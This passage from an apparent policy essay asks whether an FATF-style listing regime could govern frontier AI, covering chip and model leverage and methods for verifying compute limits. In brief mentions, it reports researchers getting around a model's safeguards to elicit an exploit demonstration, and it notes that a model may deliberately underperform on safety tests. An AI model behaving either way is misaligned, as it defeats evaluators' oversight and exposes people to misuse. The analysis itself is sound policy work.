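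Case-Ruchala and Nance challenge Morse most directly. They reran the strongest test of the market argument with a more complete record of FATF listings and newer statistical methods, and found no significant link between listing and cross-border bank liabilities, portfolio flows, direct investment or World Bank aid. They argue that banks have better information than the FATF gives them. A bank may have to consult dozens of official lists, many of which conflict, and it can buy a risk profile of an individual customer from a specialist firm, so a warning about the customer's whole country adds little.

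Selection can't easily explain these null results. If weak countries lose investment for other reasons, a study that ignores this will exaggerate the harm from listing. Anticipation is a better explanation. In late 1999, months before the FATF published its first list, several large banks, including Deutsche Bank and the Bank of New York, stopped handling dollar payments for Nauru, Palau and Vanuatu. The FATF listed Nauru the following June, so a comparison of Nauru's payments just before and just after that date would have missed much of the damage. Palau and Vanuatu had lost their dollar payments too, although the FATF never put them on that list. Annual data can also hide an effect by averaging a bad quarter with three ordinary ones.

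Listing probably reduces the money coming into the average listed country, though by much less than the IMF estimate suggests. The losses also vary widely between countries. Lagarda and Verastegui found them concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in those more open to trade and foreign capital.

Fear of being listed may be enough to make governments act. In Case-Ruchala and Nance's account, reluctant states pass laws because they believe listing is costly, even though the evidence for the cost is weak. This would still support the premise, but less firmly. While a real loss keeps hurting a country that does nothing, a mistaken fear might disappear once a few countries had been listed for a couple of years and their finance ministries noticed that money was still coming in.

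### South Africa on the grey list

South Africa is one of the few FATF members to have gone through the whole process. Its 2021 evaluation found shortcomings in 20 of the 40 Recommendations and weak results on all 11 outcomes. In December 2022, two months before a decision on listing, the government enacted two laws. One amended several acts so that authorities could find out who owned or controlled companies and trusts and supervise more kinds of business. The other strengthened the law on terrorism and its financing.

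The laws came too late to stop the FATF from listing South Africa in February 2023. Most of the legislation was in place by then, so the plan's 22 tasks were mainly about using it. Prosecutors had to bring more cases of complex money laundering and terrorist financing, supervisors had to inspect lawyers and estate agents, and police had to use financial intelligence and ask other countries for help more often. South African companies began reporting their real owners to the national registry in 2023, whereas the United States stopped requiring this of most of its own companies in 2025.

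In June 2025 the FATF judged that South Africa had substantially completed the plan, and assessors visited in July. In October the plenary removed South Africa from the list, along with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria (FATF, 2025).

The order of events supports the premise. Parliament passed the laws under the threat of listing, and the agencies used them more once the country was on the list. But South Africa had also just finished a four-year public inquiry into how businessmen close to a former president had looted state companies. Many South Africans already wanted more prosecutions for financial crime, regardless of the FATF's views, and the FATF gave them a deadline. Delisting doesn't settle whether the agencies will keep bringing the extra cases now that the deadline has passed.

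### The burden on poor countries

South Africa has large banks, a capable treasury and a seat in the plenary. Most listed countries have much less. In *FATF February 2026 Plenary*, Ibekaku-Nwagwu (2026) counts 22 of Africa's 54 states that went on the grey list in the last round of evaluations and stayed there for an average of three years. Ibekaku-Nwagwu, who chairs the anti-corruption committee of the Commonwealth Lawyers Association, attributes many of the failures to a lack of money and trained staff, not to unwillingness. A bigger threat does little to help, because a country with only a handful of investigators who understand company accounts can't quickly produce a sustained rise in complex prosecutions.

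Listing often hurts people who were not responsible for the failures that led to it. If a correspondent bank closes an account, importers pay more for credit and migrants pay more to send money home, while the officials who neglected to supervise casinos keep their jobs. Collin and colleagues note that listed countries are poorer on average, so developing countries probably feel the effects more strongly.

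The FATF's lists only partly explain why banks have withdrawn. The number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, in both listed and unlisted countries. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, the largest one serving Somalia, which was on neither list at the time. Barclays feared a penalty like the one HSBC had just paid. Ending the grey list would therefore not bring all the banks back, but a listing gives a bank one more reason to leave a country where it earns little.

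The FATF has responded by changing which countries it reviews. In the current round, it prioritizes a country with bad enough ratings if the country is a FATF member, is high-income by the World Bank's definition, or has a financial sector worth more than $10 billion, twice the previous threshold. It reviews a country the UN classes as least developed only if that country poses a significant risk, and then gives it two years to improve before a possible listing, compared with one year for other countries.

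This is a real concession, though it is too early to see its effect. The four countries that joined the grey list in 2026 (Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Iraq, and Bosnia and Herzegovina) all had evaluations from 2024, under the previous round's rules. The number of African countries on the list fell from eight in February to four in October, but only because four countries finished their plans. Namibia and Algeria left in June, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo followed. The new rules also don't help a country such as Kenya, which is too big for the exemption and still short of investigators. A cautious bank can still read a poor country's evaluation even if the FATF does not list that country.

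The change also makes the FATF concentrate on the countries through which criminals can move the most money. This is sensible, but listing often hurts these countries least. Kuwait, for example, can lose a few correspondent accounts more easily than Haiti can. An AI body would have the same problem if the countries most afraid of its list were the ones without frontier labs.

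## Whether chips and model access give the leverage that the dollar gives

A grey-listed country loses money mainly because banks that handle dollars would rather drop a small customer than risk a large fine. An AI body would need something else to withhold. Altman's forum would control access to frontier models, and Belfield's agency would control access to chips. A body could also withhold cloud computing, in which customers rent chips over the internet. The argument's third premise is that control of these things gives the United States leverage comparable to its leverage in finance.

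### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most developed plan for using FATF-style pressure to enforce AI rules. A group of like-minded states would create an International AI Organization to certify countries, and each country would regulate its own companies. To earn a certificate, a country would need laws that met an international minimum and the capacity to enforce them. Assessors would probably judge countries partly by outcomes, as the FATF does.

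National regulators would deal with the labs, so a country with frontier developers would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors would steal the labs' secrets. A country without a regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies but would still have to impose any penalties itself. The plan covers only civilian AI.

In one version of the standards, countries would license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Data centers could not sell computing power to an unlicensed lab. The training threshold is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's, and regulators would have to keep adjusting it.

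Certified countries would put pressure on an uncertified country through trade. They would refuse products whose supply chains include its AI, and would refuse to sell it chips, models and other inputs. If Türkiye lost its certificate, a German carmaker could no longer buy a part that a Turkish supplier had designed with a Turkish model, and a Turkish lab could no longer buy Nvidia chips from any certified country.

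Each certified country might also have to write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate. Governments usually prefer to leave the burden of punishing an offender to others, but under this rule punishment would be the default, and avoiding it would take political effort. The FATF's Recommendation 19 is a milder version, requiring countries to be able to apply countermeasures when the FATF calls for them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one key market left, others might drop their bans too.

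The import ban looks like the weaker half of the plan. A car part designed with an unlicensed model looks the same as any other, and Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. The ban would also cause trouble for the United States. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs warned that removing these models later would take years, and that they proposed barring the models only from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If China had no certificate, Washington would have to either go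 much further than the chairs proposed or hold foreign companies to a rule it did not apply to its own.

Most of the leverage would therefore have to come from exports.

### The dollar and its three possible counterparts

| | Dollar payments | Advanced chips | Cloud computing | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | US regulators and large banks | US designers, with essential suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Mostly US companies | A handful of US labs |
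| How fast it can end | Days | New sales stop at once, but delivered chips work for years | Hours | Hours |
| Whether firms enforce it unasked | Yes, for fear of fines | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, against Chinese customers |
| Substitutes | Few | Chinese chips, scarce outside China | Smaller providers or a country's own data centers | Open-weight models, some months behind |

The dollar gives leverage largely because it has no close substitute. The dollar was on one side of 89 percent of currency trades in the Bank for International Settlements' 2025 survey, and a country that loses its dollar accounts may struggle to pay for oil or medicine. AI models are easier to replace, since a country that loses access to the best one can use the next best.

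Control over leading chips is split among several countries. Nvidia designs them in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from ASML, a Dutch company. The United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology, much as it claims authority over payments that pass through New York. It still needs its allies' cooperation, and they have started to set conditions. The European Union joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, in late June 2026. According to *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026), France dropped its objections only after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on ASML's machines.

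Chip sellers' incentives differ even more from those of banks. A bank loses little by dropping a small country, but a chip seller may lose a lot. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, an order for 10,000 chips is worth $300 million, and the seller risks a penalty only if it breaks an export rule. Nvidia has repeatedly designed weaker chips for China that fell just within the American limits of the time. Because chip sellers do business up to the legal limit, while banks stay well within it, an AI body's list would have little effect beyond what governments wrote into law. In compensation, governments could choose the size of the penalty, which the FATF cannot do.

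Cloud companies have even less reason to refuse customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports no caps on how much computing power Chinese customers can rent, even on chips too advanced to sell to China. The providers do not publish how much these customers rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a know-your-customer scheme to find out how China uses this computing power. Banks have had such a rule since the FATF's first Recommendations.

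Cloud computing could still give a state more leverage than chip sales. A provider can cut off access to a rented chip the same day, but a chip the customer owns will keep working through any dispute unless built-in monitoring lets someone else restrict its use. A government that wanted lasting leverage would rent out computing power and sell fewer chips, though customers who understood this would prefer to buy.

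Frontier labs, like banks, have sometimes cut off customers without being ordered to. OpenAI blocked developers in China from its models in July 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. But the labs were applying their own policies to one rival country. Nobody knows whether they would give up customers in Kenya or Vietnam because an international body had put those countries on a list.

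### China's chips

The best evidence on Chinese hardware points to a large American lead. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many chips were inside one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the roofs in satellite images, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales.

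Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips, with a wide uncertainty range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, and Horinger will probably remain far behind until at least 2028. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

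The gap in production is larger still. Huawei's 2026 flagship chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, and Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips this year to Nvidia's 6 million. Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind through 2030, mainly because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

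Smuggling would do little to change this. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it running. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

China is less short of buildings and electricity than of chips, so it can build very large sites for weaker chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer under American export restrictions, has finished a one-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. A site of that size filled with chips as efficient as Horinger's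 would have perhaps a quarter to a third of Colossus 2's capacity.

DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, shows how quickly Chinese labs are adapting. SemiAnalysis earlier reported that DeepSeek ran its models mostly on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. By December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek also plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei chips, as Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Running a finished model is easier than training one, so this is better evidence that China can serve its own users than that it can match the largest American training runs.

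Chinese chips are hardly an alternative for other countries yet. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips globally because demand in China exceeds what it can make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A government that wants a large data center in the next few years needs American-designed chips, whatever it thinks of American policy.

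### Chinese models

Models are much easier to replace. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, and attributed the American advantage to the total supply of chips. The prediction was somewhat early, but the best Chinese models are now only months behind. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Chinese labs were releasing open-weight models that rivaled Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's strongest models until that month.

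Once a developer has published a model's parameters, no government can recall them. A country cut off by American labs can download Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi and run it on the chips it already has. It would have a somewhat worse model and have to pay for its own computers, but it would not need permission from any other country, including China.

Falling costs also limit how long a cutoff is effective. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. A country cut off from the newest models would get the same abilities later for much less.

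A few months can still matter a great deal in cybersecurity. If a new model can find flaws in a bank's software, banks that get it first can fix them before attackers have a comparable model. Access to the strongest models is therefore probably worth most to other governments in the months after a release, and the United States has already withheld access during that period.

### The tiered chip rule of January 2025

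The Biden administration made the most ambitious attempt to ration chips by country. A rule it published on January 15, 2025, days before leaving office, would have let the United States and 18 allies obtain advanced AI chips almost without restriction, while denying nearly all access to countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia.

Most countries fell in between. Each could import roughly 50,000 top-end chips through 2027, not counting small orders of up to about 1,700. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. Companies that met strict security standards could apply for much larger allowances. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of the most powerful closed models.

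The middle group included India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. The grouping split the European Union, with ten members in the top group and 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle. The European Commission, Nvidia and Microsoft all objected. Nvidia would have lost sales, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the middle group would turn to China.

The Trump administration announced on May 13 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. That same week, President Trump was in the Gulf promoting AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in the rule's middle group.

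The rule resembled the export half of jurisdictional certification, except that no country could reach the top group by passing a good AI safety law. Washington grouped countries largely by alliance and by the risk that chips would be diverted to China. The main requirements never took effect, so the rule provides no evidence on whether quotas change what governments do.

The American rule on chip quotas is better evidence about how reliable an anchor state would be. A bank can leave Haiti without a minister having to defend the decision, but a chip quota is a public act that every new administration can undo under pressure from exporters and allies. Other governments had about four months to plan around the American rule before the United States withdrew it. Trager and colleagues suggest that states write matching bans into their own laws, but warn that the arrangement could collapse. If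 other governments had adopted such bans, the American withdrawal might have set off that collapse.

### The order of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model: Fable 5, which had heavy safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

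Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. This is the closest AI has come to the way banks abandon whole countries, because Anthropic cut off all users when it could not tell permitted ones from forbidden ones. However, Anthropic was acting under a direct order.

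The government had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Foreigners had lost access to Fable 5 over something they could still do with a Chinese model.

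Washington reversed the order in stages. On June 26 it cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners," as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic restored the model to a number of American organizations. On June 30, after 18 days, the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that this included "deemed exports," the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner already in the country. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

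Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, a share of its computing power and quick warnings about serious flaws. At the government's request, OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers.

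The United States therefore quickly got a lot from an American company, but it got nothing from foreign governments because it had not asked them for anything. None of them had broken a rule, and none could have regained access by changing a law. A country on the grey list at least has an action plan for getting off it. After June, other governments knew that they could lose access to frontier models overnight, but they did not know what they could do to keep it.

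### Europe and Canada respond

Two days after the order, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said, "It is never a good idea to have one option," as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). According to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), he did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing but thought Canada would be at fault if it failed to diversify. *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, called the order a significant step toward making such cutoffs normal.

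The European Commission warned that measures of this kind must not discriminate. According to The Decoder, European experts disagreed about what to do next. Some wanted a huge joint investment in European AI. Others thought that Europe could not catch up, because it lacked large data centers and the electricity to run them, and that it should secure its access through contracts and trade policy.

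The EU tried to get such a promise. Its most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration and asked first for guaranteed access to American chips and models. Reiners reports that Viola came home without even an informal guarantee, but thinks Europeans exaggerate the danger. Reiners sees the order as a hasty reaction to a security scare, and argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without shutting down its most profitable companies. That is plausible, but it gives a European minister little reassurance, because a hospital that depends on the model loses access whatever the motive.

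The order's influence on Europe was limited. The Commission had already published its plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology, including new laws on chips, cloud computing and AI, on June 3, nine days before the order (Fortune, 2026). European companies were also still buying American technology. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* gives the example of Thales, a French defense company that signed a partnership with Google Cloud in May, and notes that the EU relies on outsiders for more than 80 percent of its key digital products. The order gave supporters of European AI a very good argument without increasing their supply of chips.

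### Countries that need access and a rival that builds its own

Chips and model access give the United States more leverage over countries that depend on its technology than over countries that can build their own. The clearest success is with the United Arab Emirates. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese technology companies. Under American pressure, it began removing the equipment and sold its Chinese holdings, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. G42 wanted American chips, China could not supply an equivalent, and the United States government had made clear what it wanted in return.

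Many governments are in a similar position, and an AI regime could use this. The AI equivalent of an offshore financial center would be a country that hosted a large data center for developers trying to escape the rules at home. Such a country would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, so certified exporters could probably stop it. In the compliance model, it loses much more from being excluded than from following the rules.

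American pressure has worked differently on China. The export controls that began in October 2022 have slowed its chipmaking, but they were meant to hold China back and came with no list of reforms for it to complete. China also has leverage of its own. SemiAnalysis cites Lutnick as saying that the United States had to resume some Nvidia sales to get China to restart shipments of critical materials. In September 2025, China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, so a threat to withhold chips gives the United States little leverage.

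The third premise therefore holds for most countries but not for China, which matters most after the United States. The FATF didn't face quite this problem, because its founders included nearly all the large financial centers of the time, and the countries it needed to pressure were mostly small and dependent on those centers. Frontier AI is concentrated in the United States and China, and neither can shut the other out without unacceptable losses.

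### Whether the lead lasts long enough

Using this leverage gives other countries a reason to escape it. The Trump administration accepted that argument in 2025 when it relaxed the controls on Nvidia's sales to China. According to Reiners, it reasoned that shortages were helping Huawei take over the market. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes the same process in software, where Chinese developers learned to build models that need less computing power and run on Chinese chips.

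The dollar's history is a reason not to overstate this point. Fear of a rival clearing system helped defeat the Kerry Amendment, but the dollar still dominates after three decades and many rounds of sanctions. Substitutes for chips and model access would also take time, since Europe would need years to build its data centers and Huawei cannot fill its orders at home. Epoch AI found the software for Chinese chips unstable and poorly documented, which gave Chinese developers practical reasons to prefer Western chips when they could get them.

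People use the dollar largely because everyone else does, which protects its position even when they resent it. AI models have much less of this protection. A company can often switch to another model by changing a few lines of code, and many American companies have already switched to Chinese ones to save money. Chips have less protection than the dollar but more than models, because developers have to rewrite and retest their software before switching.

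The American lead in chips also depends on American decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calculated that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An anchor state that sold chips on that scale would give up the advantage that the rest of its plan relied on.

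If Washington keeps the controls, its lead in chips will probably last through 2030, the last year Somala and Bye forecast. By Keohane's reasoning, that might be long enough to start a lasting body, but the FATF took almost 11 years to publish its first black list, and the dollar was still dominant when it did. An AI body that began work in 2027 and moved at the same pace would publish its first list in 2038.

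## What assessors could verify about frontier AI

Leverage over other states is of little use to an AI regime unless someone can tell which of them comply. The argument's fourth premise is that assessors can tell, but whether they can depends heavily on what they have to check. They might have to check whether a state has passed certain laws, whether its regulator enforces them, or whether a particular developer has kept to a limit.

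Assessors can check the first two with the FATF's method of reading laws and then questioning officials and companies. But they can't use it to establish whether a lab has trained a larger model than the law allows. For that, someone has to examine the computers, or records that the lab could not easily falsify.

California's SB 53 is a good test case. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the law, explains that it lets developers design their own safeguards and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. Foreign assessors could easily read the law, then ask the state's emergency services office how many incident reports it had received and what it did about them. The study argues that California needs stronger ways of evaluating models and fuller information about serious incidents. Assessors might therefore rate the law highly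 and the regulator moderately without knowing whether a lab's figures were true.

Regulators may not know how much computing power developers use in training. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures. None of them has an independent way to check those figures, so assessors who rely on a regulator's knowledge will miss whatever the regulator missed.

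Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are confident that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, were more guarded. They judged that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project, but not rules about what data centers compute. They thought five years of serious effort would make such rules verifiable, but that rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify.

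### Following the chips

Most verification proposals focus on compute, the processing power that AI needs, because chips are easier to find and count than algorithms or data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that training frontier AI takes large clusters of chips and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

To create a chip register, the manufacturer would give each chip an identity number and report its first buyer, and every later owner would report where it installed the chip and when it sold or scrapped it. Inspectors would pick numbers at random and check whether those chips were at their reported locations. Between visits, a server at a known location could send a chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than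 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that such location checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

No international register of AI chips exists, though analysts already use customs data to trace smuggling routes. Ansari thinks building one would take engineering work but no new research. It would miss smuggled chips and many chips sold before it opened. Unless it also covered gaming hardware, it would miss the best consumer graphics cards, which Harack and colleagues consider nearly as capable as specialized AI chips. A register run by the United States would cover Nvidia's chips well, but would cover Huawei's only if China cooperated. Any register would show only where chips were, not how they were being used.

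To bill customers, cloud providers already record how many chips each one uses and for how long. The UN board describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud provider confirms the notice before releasing the chips. The board considers this technically feasible. Software can also recognize training from a job's power use and network traffic, and Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. Even without disguise, if a provider runs 10,000 large jobs a month that are not AI training, and the software mistakes 5 percent of them for training, it will raise 500 false alarms.

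The billing records exist, but the reporting scheme is still a proposal. A 2023 American executive order called for providers to identify foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Even a working scheme would miss computers that are not rented out, including those that armies and the largest AI companies own. Customers could also stay below a reporting threshold by dividing a job among several providers. Ansari cites a calculation in which the training of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, is divided into 58 pieces of 10²² operations each. Providers would have to share information about their customers to detect this.

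### Looking inside the data center

Before an inspection, a state would declare each site, its chips and its power supply. Inspectors would then count the racks, compare serial numbers with the register, trace the network cables and read the electricity meters. Ansari rates this as possible today because it needs no new technology, but it does need an international inspectorate, and none exists for AI. Inspectors would also find it hard to see what the chips were computing, because a room full of chips training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Satellites and infrared cameras can help find undeclared sites, but they have the same difficulty showing what the chips are computing.

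Inspectors could leave equipment behind, as nuclear inspectors leave cameras and seals. The UN board describes power meters and network monitors that detect tampering and send their readings to a remote verifier. These readings would help distinguish training a model from serving users, because thousands of chips training one model have to exchange data constantly, while chips serving users can work in smaller groups.

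A more ambitious device would turn the traffic passing through it into a short code. The code reveals nothing about the data, but if the owner later gives a checker the data, the checker can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has changed the data. Harack and colleagues think developers could have such devices ready in as little as several months of focused work. The devices don't need the most advanced chips, so rival states could build them together or take them apart. But the cost and difficulty of installing them everywhere are unknown.

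Chips could also monitor themselves. One design counts a chip's operations and stops the chip when its license runs out. In another, the chip's built-in software saves codes that identify snapshots of a model during training. An inspector then reruns the training between two snapshots to see whether it produces the later one. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's software.

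Ansari reports that tamper-resistant counters have no working prototype. By one estimate they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A program that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then the United States might have lost its lead in chips, and with it the leverage to make everyone adopt the counters.

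China would also have to trust Nvidia that a counter on its chips did nothing but count, because nobody can examine the whole of an advanced chip without destroying it. Some of the experts the UN board cites thought that developing hardware to verify an agreement between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and others thought it was impossible.

### Testing models and talking to staff

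Some developers already give Britain's AISI early access to a model, and its staff test whether the model can, for example, help with a cyberattack. A test can catch a small model with dangerous abilities, which a limit on compute would miss. But testing doesn't cover models that the developer keeps to itself, and a model may deliberately do badly on the test. The developer could also release a different version from the one it submitted. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by Tsinghua University, Dong suggests keeping tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, which would help with this last problem.

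Inspectors can also interview engineers without a manager in the room and compare the answers with the records. An employee who knows of a secret training run can report it, if the law protects whistleblowers, as SB 53 does for some lab staff. Both methods are quick to set up and can expose things that no meter would record, such as an order to split a run into smaller pieces. Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable to support an agreement alone. In many countries, an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a military project would be committing a crime.

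*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by Chinese and Western researchers, sorts verification methods into approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It treats the three as complementary and notes that the methods vary in maturity.

| Method | In use | Prototype or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Export licenses, analysis of customs data | International register, location checks |
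| Cloud reporting | Billing records | Advance notice of large runs, sharing between providers |
| Data-center inspection | No international inspections of AI sites | Inspectorate, monitors left on site |
| Monitoring in chips | Confidential computing on small numbers of chips | Tamper-resistant counters, proof of training |
| Outside testing | Voluntary tests before release | Proof that the tested and released models match |
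| Interviews and whistleblowers | Interviews by invitation, some legal protection | A right for foreign inspectors to question staff |

### Checking one report

Suppose that a regime bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. A state with 100,000 declared H100 chips reports that no such run took place last year. (The state is invented.)

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, which is realistic for training, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29,000 chips for 100 days. The state has 36.5 million chip-days a year, so a forbidden run would use only 8 percent of them. To rule one out, assessors have to account for more than 92 percent of the time on the state's chips. They might go about it like this:

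1. They add up the chipmakers' sales and the customs records and subtract scrapped chips. The result should be 100,000.
2. They visit the declared sites, count the chips and check a sample of serial numbers.
3. They read the electricity meters. With cooling and other equipment, each busy chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the meters show roughly how many chips were working in each month.
4. They use billing records and the labs' own logs to divide the busy time among users, and add up each customer's use across providers.
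5. They examine the largest jobs, using network records or saved snapshots, to see which were training and whether several of them were stages of a single run.
6. They ask the engineers who ran those jobs what the jobs were for.

If all of this agreed, the report would be credible. A cooperative state could open its sites and records for the first four steps today, though some records would be incomplete. The fifth step needs equipment that nobody has installed for this purpose. Without it, assessors would have to rely largely on developers' descriptions of their own work.

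The state could evade even a perfect check of its declared chips by using undeclared ones. With 10,000 hidden chips, it could complete a forbidden run in 290 days. Those chips would draw about 14 megawatts, which is within the range of an ordinary data center. Satellite estimates like the one for Horinger are too rough to reveal that many missing chips. A spy or a whistleblower would be the best hope of finding the hidden site.

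Gains in efficiency are a worse problem because the state doesn't have to lie. Suppose the computing needed to build an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations last year, which was over the threshold, would take 4 × 10²⁵ this year. The state could train it, truthfully report that it had stayed below the threshold and pass every inspection. It could also download a powerful open-weight model and adapt it to a new purpose, typically with less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training.

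The regime could lower its threshold every year, but it would then have to watch more and smaller data centers. It would also need to know how quickly efficiency was improving, and labs keep that secret. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. The research limits could slow the gains in efficiency, but they would be hard to enforce because a few researchers with a new idea are much harder to find than a data center.

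### How far nuclear safeguards are a guide

The chip count in this example is modelled on IAEA inspections, in which inspectors compare a nuclear plant's accounts with their own measurements. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. It has used that figure for decades because the amount a bomb needs has not fallen quickly. A threshold for chips would go out of date sooner, since the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. Unlike plutonium, a trained model can also be copied, and the copy can be on another continent within hours.

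The IAEA's standard of proof is easier to adopt. A seal on a container of nuclear material shows whether someone has opened it, even though it can't stop them. Ansari recommends the same standard for chips. A government laboratory could alter a few chips, but would find it very hard to alter thousands without leaving traces. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda (2026) likewise warns against designing verification around the worst case.

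The compliance model also supports this, since inspectors in the model did not have to catch every state that faked compliance. But nobody knows whether the methods for verifying AI would catch enough of them. For example, Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

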